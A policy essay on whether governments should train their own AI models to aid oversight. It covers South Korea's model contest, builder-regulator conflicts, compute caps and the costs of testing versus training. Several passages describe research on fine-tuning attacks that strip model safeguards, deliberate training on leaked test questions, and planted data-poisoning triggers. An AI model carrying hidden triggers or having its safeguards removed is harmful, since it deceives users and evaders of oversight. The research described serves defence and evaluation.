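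The rest of the argument is about dependence on American models. In national security and in winner-takes-most markets, a slightly worse model can mean losing. America may restrict its best models because they are dangerous, because rivals copy them by training on their answers, or because access is useful in diplomacy. Open-weight models are an uncertain substitute because their makers may stop publishing them, and Chinese ones might contain hidden behaviour. The author therefore wants state-backed laboratories to pool their countries' engineers and chips to improve on the best open models, without competing with the best closed ones. Access to American models would stay the priority, but the home-grown model would always be available and would give its owner something to bargain with.

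Unlike a steelworks, which can run for decades once built, a laboratory of this kind would have to keep pace with the best open models indefinitely. It would have a performance target from its first day, whereas a teaching programme would acquire one only after drifting from its purpose. The laboratory's engineers would learn a great deal, but the author does not suggest that they should help anyone oversee frontier AI.

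Olivia Shen reaches the opposite conclusion for Australia in an article for the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, written after the United States lifted the controls. She cites a forecast that training a frontier model will cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027. She also points out that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all invested heavily in domestic AI, but none has a model that performs as well as the leading American or Chinese ones. She would rather Australia spent its money on critical minerals, data centres and specialised datasets, and used its position as an ally to ask for early access.

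Shen also suggests that when somebody claims to have broken a model's safeguards, independent experts should test the claim before a government blocks the model, and that Australia's AI Safety Institute could help. Such testing would have been useful in June. Her argument about cost is convincing against building an Australian rival to Mythos, but it barely applies to a small model for training officials, and she accepts that investing in domestic AI improves a country's skills.

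Simon Grimm argues in *Getting frontier access* that Europe's safety institutes could get their governments access to American models. He wrote it three days before the June order, just after Germany had announced its own AI Security Institute. Such institutes already deal with the companies and ideally employ people who understand the models. They could build long-term relationships with the companies, then arrange for armies and intelligence agencies to run American models on isolated computers in their own countries. His precedent is Trident, under which Britain controls its own nuclear weapons but relies on America for maintenance. A model that arrived a few weeks late would still be much better than one that lagged by a year.

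Grimm argues that people who only see weak models don't take the risks of strong ones seriously. Staff at the European Commission, for example, were still using GPT-4o late in 2025, and had to use old Llama models for confidential documents. A government could correct this by giving its officials better tools, without training a model.

His plan would weaken oversight, though. An institute that has to persuade Anthropic to supply its country's armed forces will hesitate to publish something that embarrasses Anthropic. Britain's institute already depends on the companies' goodwill to test their models, and it would depend on it much more if the defence ministry were waiting for a delivery from them. A testing body, too, can therefore shift from judging the companies to doing business with them.

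### South Korea's contest

South Korea's programme shows what happens when a government judges a national model by its distance from the frontier. Oversight was never the programme's purpose, so it is not an example of a teaching programme turning into competition over capability.

Fifteen consortia applied in 2025 and the science ministry chose five. It planned to drop a team about every six months until two remained. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for investors, puts the budget at around $350 million. In the first round the government rented about 3,000 chips for the three teams that needed them and spent about $45 million on data. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only one accepted.

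Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, a review by outside experts for 35 and tests with users for 25. In August 2026 the ministry compared the models with the world's best on an index of many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus led with 63 points, so to meet the 95% target a Korean model needed:

0.95 × 63 ≈ 60

The start-up Motif Technologies came closest with 47, or about 75% of the leader's score. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the other three teams, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, scored 37, 35 and 31. An index score is not really a percentage of ability, but the bigger problem is that the target rises whenever an American company releases a better model, so every Korean team falls further short without having done anything wrong.

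The ministry then eliminated Motif, which had come last with both the experts and the users. Motif objected and asked to see the detailed scores. Kan and colleagues also criticise the decision, saying that the users knew whose model they were trying and that the experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". The decision is partly defensible, since a model that leads on benchmarks can be unpleasant to use. But Motif had fewer than 30 employees and had spent only about $15 million on computing, including experiments. If the programme's aim had been to build expertise, the ministry would have tried hard to keep those people involved, wherever Motif ranked. Kan and colleagues think the company may now have to leave the country to find money and chips.

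On the day it announced the results, the ministry published a table showing the gap between Korean and American models and said it might restructure the project. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had by then been in charge of the contest for over a year. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that Bae said that month that the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". By October the ministry had a plan for a separate frontier model. According to Nam, 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of NVIDIA's newest chips and 800 billion won for training data. The state would invest as a shareholder, and companies would have to match its money.

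The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that giving each company another 1,000 chips would not be enough to keep up. In an interview published by Ahn (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, he called the future model an asset for national security and strategy. He thought competing on equal terms with the American companies was unrealistic, so he aimed to come close to the best Chinese models. The ministry first planned to give the job to the contest's two winners, but Bae told parliament that raising their allotment from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism. On 2 December parliament passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and people to start work on a top-level model, according to Kim (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*.

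Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, pointed out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began. "What was lacking was our strategy," he wrote. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a research centre on AI policy at Gachon University, told Lee that the first project was also meant to build a frontier model, and that the frontier will be different again next year. If he is right, the second programme may have the same trouble as the first.

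The contest produced some expertise. An industry official credited it with enlarging the country's pool of talent, and Motif's model suggests some of this talent is very good. But nearly all of these people work for companies. The ministry has described the frontier project as an answer to cyberattacks, security needs and problems facing humanity, and has not said it should help officials understand other developers' models.

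### When the builder also regulates

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known example of a body that both promoted a dangerous technology and regulated it. Congress created it in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme, including weapons production. A 1954 law allowed commercial nuclear power for the first time and told the commission to encourage the new industry and keep it safe, while it went on making nuclear weapons. A short history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work, calls these duties in many respects inseparable and yet incompatible. The Atomic Energy Commission put its military and promotional work first, and people gradually stopped trusting it on safety.

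During the 1960s a growing number of critics called the Atomic Energy Commission's rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of power plants. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for regulation and development, according to the NRC's *Our History*. President Ford signed the law that October. The NRC took over safety, and a new research agency took over development. That agency became part of the Department of Energy three years later, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). So the department whose laboratories now train AuroraGPT descends from the agency that took over development.

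The split removed the conflict of interest but did not prevent a serious accident. Half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, four years after the NRC opened. The NRC then paid much more attention to operator training and to small equipment failures that can turn into large ones. It had overlooked both for reasons that had little to do with promoting the industry.

The comparison fits some AI programmes much better than others. A small laboratory that trains models to teach officials has no industry to promote, and nobody would lose money if it criticised a company. A state that owned a frontier developer and regulated its competitors would be in the old commission's position, and outsiders would struggle to tell which of its decisions were honest.

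South Korea is heading towards this position. Its science ministry oversees the country's AI law and is about to become a shareholder in a frontier developer. Even at the speed of the Swiss chips, which are two generations older, 10,000 chips could do the following in 100 days:

10,000 × 24 hours × 100 days × 1.1 × 10^18 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice the EU's threshold for its stricter duties. A smaller overlap already exists at ETRI, the public research institute that joined one of the losing consortia and also houses South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Its engineers and testers could learn a lot from each other, but the testers might one day have to examine a model their colleagues helped make.

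China has an institution that does both kinds of work on a much larger scale. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trains the Intern family of open-weight models. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier AI risks, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. For a companion report, researchers tested models from several developers in seven areas, including cyberattacks, manipulation and self-replication. In each area they set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. They found no model beyond a red line, but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

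The Shanghai researchers have therefore both built models and published awkward findings about models in general. It is hard to say whether building models improved their tests, because testers elsewhere examine the same dangers without pretraining anything. The laboratory also sets its own risk thresholds, and one of its own models might one day exceed a strict one. However, it lacks the old nuclear commission's power, because the Cyberspace Administration of China decides which chatbots may serve the public and can in principle overrule the laboratory's judgement.

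### What could keep the programme small?

A government that wants to keep its programme from drifting into competition over capability could put the builders and the regulators in separate agencies, as the United States did with nuclear power. Britain has done something similar. Its Sovereign AI Unit invests in companies, while the AI Security Institute does the testing. But separation makes it harder for the regulator to learn from the builders. The US nuclear regulator partly solved this by having its own research office and paying the national laboratories for studies. An AI regulator could also borrow a laboratory's engineers for a few months at a time, provided they had no say over rules that affect their own model.

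A cap on training compute would be a more direct safeguard. The law might limit each of the programme's runs to 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A run of that size would cost about $1.8 million at the Swiss speed and a common rental price. Anyone could check compliance from the number of parameters and tokens. The team could still train many small models but could not chase the frontier by pretraining a bigger one. The cap would also have to cover post-training, because the team could chase the frontier that way too. As the leaders moved ahead, more of the team's knowledge would go out of date, so somebody would have to review the cap every few years without simply raising it each time.

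South Korea planned to give each winner 1,000 chips, which was a limit of sorts. The ministry had set it to save money, and when the models fell behind, it proposed ten times as many. A cap in a yearly budget lasts only until the next budget, so a government that wanted a lasting cap would need to write it into law.

Forbidding public use of the model would remove the source of the minister's problem, because journalists would have no chatbot to compare with OpenAI's. The Swiss, Singaporean, Japanese and Korean projects all published their models, so none of them has tried this. A ban would have kept outsiders from finding faults that the makers missed, and officials would have seen less of how people misuse a model. A government might compromise by letting approved researchers download the weights and giving no one else access.

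The rule would also be hard to defend in most of these countries, where taxpayers were promised a model that works in their language. It makes more sense for a programme that starts with oversight as its only aim.

Governments have tried publishing their findings more than any other safeguard. The Japanese and Swiss teams have both reported their failures openly. Once a programme is known for explaining well what went wrong, its managers can show the finance ministry something besides a ranking. Publication doesn't guarantee that a regulator will read the reports, but it does make it harder for a security agency to take over quietly, since outsiders would notice if the reports stopped.

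To avoid competing over capability, the programme would need a different measure of success. Its managers might report each year which company documents their staff helped review, which questions they suggested and whether the answers changed anything. Some of this would have to stay confidential, but parliament would learn more about the programme's value from even a short list than from its place on a leaderboard.

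### The reply that some competition is worth having

Some people would not mind if the programme drifted a little towards competition over capability. Tera Allas, an economist, compares sovereignty to insurance, whose price depends on how likely the disaster is and how bad the alternatives are. But she says that, unlike most insurance, sovereignty can bring benefits even if nothing goes wrong, because a country that builds things at home gains knowledge, skills and bargaining power (Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*). Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, adds that building a model might earn a country a seat in international talks on governing AI, since it would have technical expertise and a stake in the outcome.

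A moderate wish to keep up may also be healthy if the aim is to understand today's models. A team whose model is two years behind gets little practice with agents and large-scale reinforcement learning, and a more ambitious team would get more. Motif's $15 million suggests that moving closer to the frontier need not cost billions.

Chavez also describes the drawback, which is that governments that build AI act as "market participants, rather than regulators". The same project can give a country both better-informed diplomats and a reason to oppose rules that would hurt its own model. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much money is at stake. A diplomat whose government has spent $20 million on a teaching model can vote for strict rules without losing anything, but if the government holds shares worth billions, its finance ministry will press the diplomat to protect them.

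A country that wants a national competitor for other reasons can still use it to help with oversight. South Korea has not yet set the terms for companies to receive its 4.7 trillion won. It could ask them to open their training logs to the AI Safety Institute and lend the institute a few engineers each year, which would cost almost nothing compared with the chips.

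## How much can a government learn from smaller training projects?

Several kinds of project are more involved than testing a company's model but cheaper than building a large one like Apertus. Testing shows what a model can do, and post-training shows how easily its behaviour changes. To learn how different data would have changed the model, researchers have to train models from scratch, but these can be small. One team with members from Britain's AI Security Institute trained such models for less than half a million dollars.

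The table prices computing at $2 per chip-hour and leaves out salaries. The staff numbers are rough.

| Option | Cost of computing | Staff | What it teaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a company's model | $1,000 to $15,000 for a large test | About ten testers and specialists | What the model can do and what it refuses | Training, weights and any version the company withholds |
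| Hosting an open-weight model | $140,000 a year for eight chips | The same, plus a few engineers | The same, under the tester's own control | How the developer trained the model |
| Post-training it | Under $100 to about $500,000 | A few engineers | How behaviour changes and whether safeguards survive | Why the model knows what it knows |
| Continued pretraining | About $150,000 for 70 billion parameters | Up to 30 | How to mix data and limit forgetting | The original data and the first training run |
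| Training a small model from scratch | About $30,000 a run, and $500,000 to $2 million or more for a full study | Seven to ten researchers | What a change in the training data does | How a frontier model would respond |

Training small models from scratch comes last because an experiment needs several of them, although a single one can cost less than further pretraining of a large model.

### What testers learn without training anything

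Querying is cheap because companies charge by the token. One hacking test at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has 285 challenges and allows up to a million tokens for each. (CAISI counts tokens that the model reads at a fraction of those it writes.) When CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it compared the price with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that cost $4.50 per million tokens written. The whole test would therefore cost at most:

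285 × $4.50 ≈ $1,300

A model ten times as expensive would still cost only $13,000. Most of the money goes to the people who write the tests.

An ordinary customer can't measure everything, though. CAISI tested versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models that lacked the outer safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Only the companies can supply those versions.

Testers can evaluate an open-weight model without the developer's help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

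Testers who can't do this depend on the access they are given. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, before its developer had released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the hosting arrangement allowed only some of the usual tests, so the estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from a single set of 41 tasks. Even so, the institutes found that Kimi K3 could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, though it succeeded in only one of ten attempts and the network had no active defenders. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the developer later released the weights.

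Unpublished tests are probably the most valuable thing a testing team can own. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public software test, close to the older Opus 4.6's 79%. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek V4 looked about two months behind the American frontier on the tests its developer chose and about eight months behind on CAISI's.

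Finding these gaps required no experience of training models, but the scores do not show what caused them. The developers may have trained their models on leaked questions, or too narrowly on the kinds of task in public tests. PortBench may also be harder than the public tests.

The American government has a stake in the results of CAISI's evaluations. When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". That stake could lead CAISI to choose tests that Chinese models fail, but CAISI says it fixed its list of tests for DeepSeek V4 in advance, and it found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

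Even honest testers can miss behaviour that appears only in certain conditions. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Testers can find this by switching languages, but they would have much more trouble detecting a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

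### Changing somebody else's model

Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights can try to train away its refusals, but CAISI did not test what the model would do afterwards. A government can find out by post-training the model itself. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their own models this way in *Deep Ignorance*. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $68.

Post-training a model to be useful costs more. Ng and colleagues needed 1,024 chip-hours for their 8-billion-parameter SEA-LION model and 1,350 for the 9-billion one, which is about a week on eight chips and less than $3,000 for each model. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $530,000 on the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model, according to a table compiled by Lu and colleagues. Reinforcement learning is behind much of the recent progress, so a government that wants to study it should expect to spend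 closer to what MiniMax did.

The same table shows why officials should check such figures. It puts the 1,350 chip-hours next to the 9-billion-parameter model's 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining, which would have taken:

6 × 9 billion × 200 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

To do that in 1,350 hours, each chip would have had to run at more than twice its theoretical maximum speed. The hours can only be for post-training, as Ng and colleagues say.

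For continued pretraining, the 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION v3 gives a better idea of the cost. Lu and colleagues list 12,800 hours on one type of chip and 63,360 on another, apparently including some post-training:

12,800 + 63,360 = 76,160 chip-hours ≈ $152,000

This is about 1.3% of the 6 million chip-hours used for Apertus, a model of the same size that was trained on about 75 times as much text.

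The benefit was modest. *SEA-HELM* (2025), which presents the Singaporean team's test suite, reports average scores in five regional languages of 55.5 for Meta's original pretrained model and 58.7 for the Singaporean version. After post-training, the Singaporean model scored 67.1, compared with 61.9 for the Llama model it started from. But Meta's next model of that size, Llama 3.3, scored 64.9, so a government could have got more than half of that improvement at no cost by waiting.

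Continued pretraining is probably the least useful of these options for an overseer, unless the job involves rules on modified models. It costs about five times as much as training one small model from scratch, and the team can't remove what the original developer put in, so it can't find out what a model would be like without certain data.

### Removing dangerous biology before training

O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a developer can make an open-weight model safer, and keep it safer, by removing text about dangerous biology before pretraining. Several frontier companies had said they filtered harmful material out of their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result.

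Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led the pretraining, and Stephen Casper of Britain's AI Security Institute led the attacks on the finished models. Seven of the ten authors were affiliated with the institute. So the institute has taken part in research that trains models from scratch, even though Britain decided against a national model. But EleutherAI probably gained most of the experience of running the training.

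The team began with about 15,000 scientific papers on subjects such as dangerous viruses, used a language model to pick out technical terms, and kept 6,178 of them. A document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. The strong filter discarded every suspect document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The weaker filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed suspect documents to a small model trained to tell the dangerous papers from ordinary biology, and discarded about 5% of all documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even in the version that used the most.

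The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. It trained one on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered text, replacing the removed tokens with more of the remaining text. Each run took 128 chips about five days, or 15,632 chip-hours, which would cost about $31,000. The contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000.

The published figures also show that estimates of the compute used in a single run can differ. The usual formula gives 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each run, but the chips did about 3.1 × 10^22. Much of the difference arose because the team saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. A regulator applying a compute threshold might find a similar gap between a company's estimate from the model's architecture and one from its hardware, and the company might have an innocent explanation.

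Measuring dangerous knowledge turned out to be harder than expected. The team used the four-choice biology questions from WMDP, the same collection that Argonne planned to use, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So the team removed every question that three other models could get right from the answer choices alone, which left 868. It also prepared a second test in which the model judges each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

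The unfiltered model scored 43% on the first test and 36% on the second. With the strong filter, the scores fell to 35% and 24%, compared with 25% for guessing. The average on four general tests hardly changed, at 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weaker one.

Next, the team simulated an attacker who has the weights. It trained the models on the kind of biology papers the filter was designed to remove, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the whole attack, which was more than ten times as much training as the best of those safeguards could withstand. Circuit breaking, an older method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, soon stopped working even when the team trained the model only on harmless encyclopedia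 articles.

Nobody could have learned this by testing finished models. Testers could attack a company's filtered model to see whether the knowledge comes back, but they would have no unfiltered copy to compare it with. Another company's model could not replace that copy, because it would also differ in size, design and the rest of its data.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the relevant text. Filtering seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, their models did not become reliably harder to misuse.

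O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker equipped to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get, since creating the WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000. They also tried teaching the models false biology, but this failed, often raising the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

The models were small, worked only with text, and weren't trained as chatbots, so a regulator can't learn from the experiment how well filtering would protect a frontier model. But if a company said it couldn't afford to filter, or that filtering would ruin its model's general knowledge, the regulator could ask why the company expected results so different from the experiment's.

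### Cheating on purpose

Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, has used small models to study leaked test questions. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on French, English and computer code. Three doctoral students and four senior researchers did the work in 15 months, with grants of more than a million chip-hours, worth at least $2 million.

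Late in training, the French team deliberately mixed questions and answers from well-known tests into the data, as evaluators suspect companies of doing. Test material made up as much as 75% of the mix. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score when it was shown no worked examples first rose from 57% to 65%, less than the team had expected. Test material had to make up 16% of the mix for the model to match Qwen2, a Chinese model of similar size. An accidental leak of test material late in training is therefore unlikely to turn a mediocre model into a leading one, although an earlier leak may have a larger effect.

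The model also improved on some tests that the team had kept out of the data. Its score on a set of healthcare questions rose from 39% to as much as 56%. This is a problem for evaluators who write new questions to check for leaks, because cheating may also raise scores on the new questions if they are similar enough to the leaked ones. A test like PortBench may be a better check because the model has to produce working software rather than pick the right answer from a list.

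Godey and colleagues also found that the filters developers use to select high-quality web text tend to rate leaked test questions very highly, presumably because the questions look like good educational writing. A company could therefore increase the share of test questions in its data without meaning to. It could then truthfully tell a regulator that it had never deliberately trained on a test, even if its test scores were misleading.

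Another government could repeat part of this work by training an existing open-weight model on test questions. But unlike the French team, which knew what data its own models were trained on, it would seldom know whether the model had already been trained on those questions, since most developers don't publish their data.

The team also planted harmless data poisoning in the pretraining data of every model, including trigger phrases meant to make the model switch languages. Testers can practise on these models to find the kind of hidden behaviour that worries the House committee, then check whether they found it. This may be the best use of a small public model for a testing institute, because the institute doesn't have to train the model itself.

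France still has the models and the training code, but the study's first author, Nathan Godey, has since moved to Cornell University in the United States.

### Paying to keep the option open

Lu and colleagues give another reason to start small. A government that runs training pilots, writes its own tests and tries out the equipment can build a large model later without committing to one now. Its staff will know how to start, and it can expand more quickly if its needs change. They call this "option value" and say that simple cost comparisons often leave it out.

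They don't put a number on it, but a rough calculation is possible. Let p be the chance that the government will eventually want a large model, S the amount that early experience would save if it does, and C the cost of the small programme. On money alone, the programme is worth having if:

p × S > C

Suppose the programme costs $1 million a year for three years, and there is a one in four chance that the government will later want something like Apertus. To pay for itself, the programme would have to save more than $12 million on that larger project. The project would cost between $17 million and $57 million, so the early experience would have to cut its cost by about 20% to 70%, which is a lot to expect from a few pilots.

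The argument is stronger if the pilots are useful even when no large model follows. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, produced a result that regulators can use now. The option may also save more time than money. If Britain's promised law covers training plans, the AI Security Institute will need reviewers straight away, and a team starting from nothing might take more than a year to learn the job.

An option like this loses value when people leave or their knowledge goes out of date. Lu and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as new regulation, a change in a supplier's terms or a big improvement in open models. For an overseer, the most important reason to reconsider would be a new duty to judge how companies train their models.

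### Do small models mislead?

A small project could give officials false confidence if large models behave differently. In the French experiments, training on leaked tests raised scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 0.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 4.4 for the 8-billion one and 15.0 for the 24-billion one. Some of the difference may be due to how much test material each model was trained on. Still, a team that had trained only the smallest model would have concluded that leaked questions have little effect on scores.

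Singapore's newest models show a similar pattern. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that further training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's regional score by 5.5 points and the 120-billion-parameter model's by 14.1. A team that tried the method only on the smaller model might have decided it wasn't worth the money.

In these cases the effect went in the same direction in the small model but was much smaller than in the large one. A problem can also be completely absent from the small model, as the larger Apertus model's weak response near the end of pretraining was from the smaller one. So a result from one small model is better evidence that an effect can happen than that it can't, or that it will stay small.

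The result about dangerous biology has some support from experiments on smaller models. O'Brien and colleagues cite one on models of up to 500 million parameters that reached similar conclusions, which suggests that the effect holds across at least a fourteenfold increase in size. But frontier models are far larger and might infer some of the missing biology from harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues want someone to measure how the effect changes as models grow.

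A government could start cheaply by training each version of a model at two or three sizes. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on the same text as the 6.9-billion one would add only about 15% to the computing bill. If the effect shrinks or grows between the two, officials will know not to assume it stays the same at the frontier. They can then ask the company, which can afford much larger experiments, for results at the next few sizes up.
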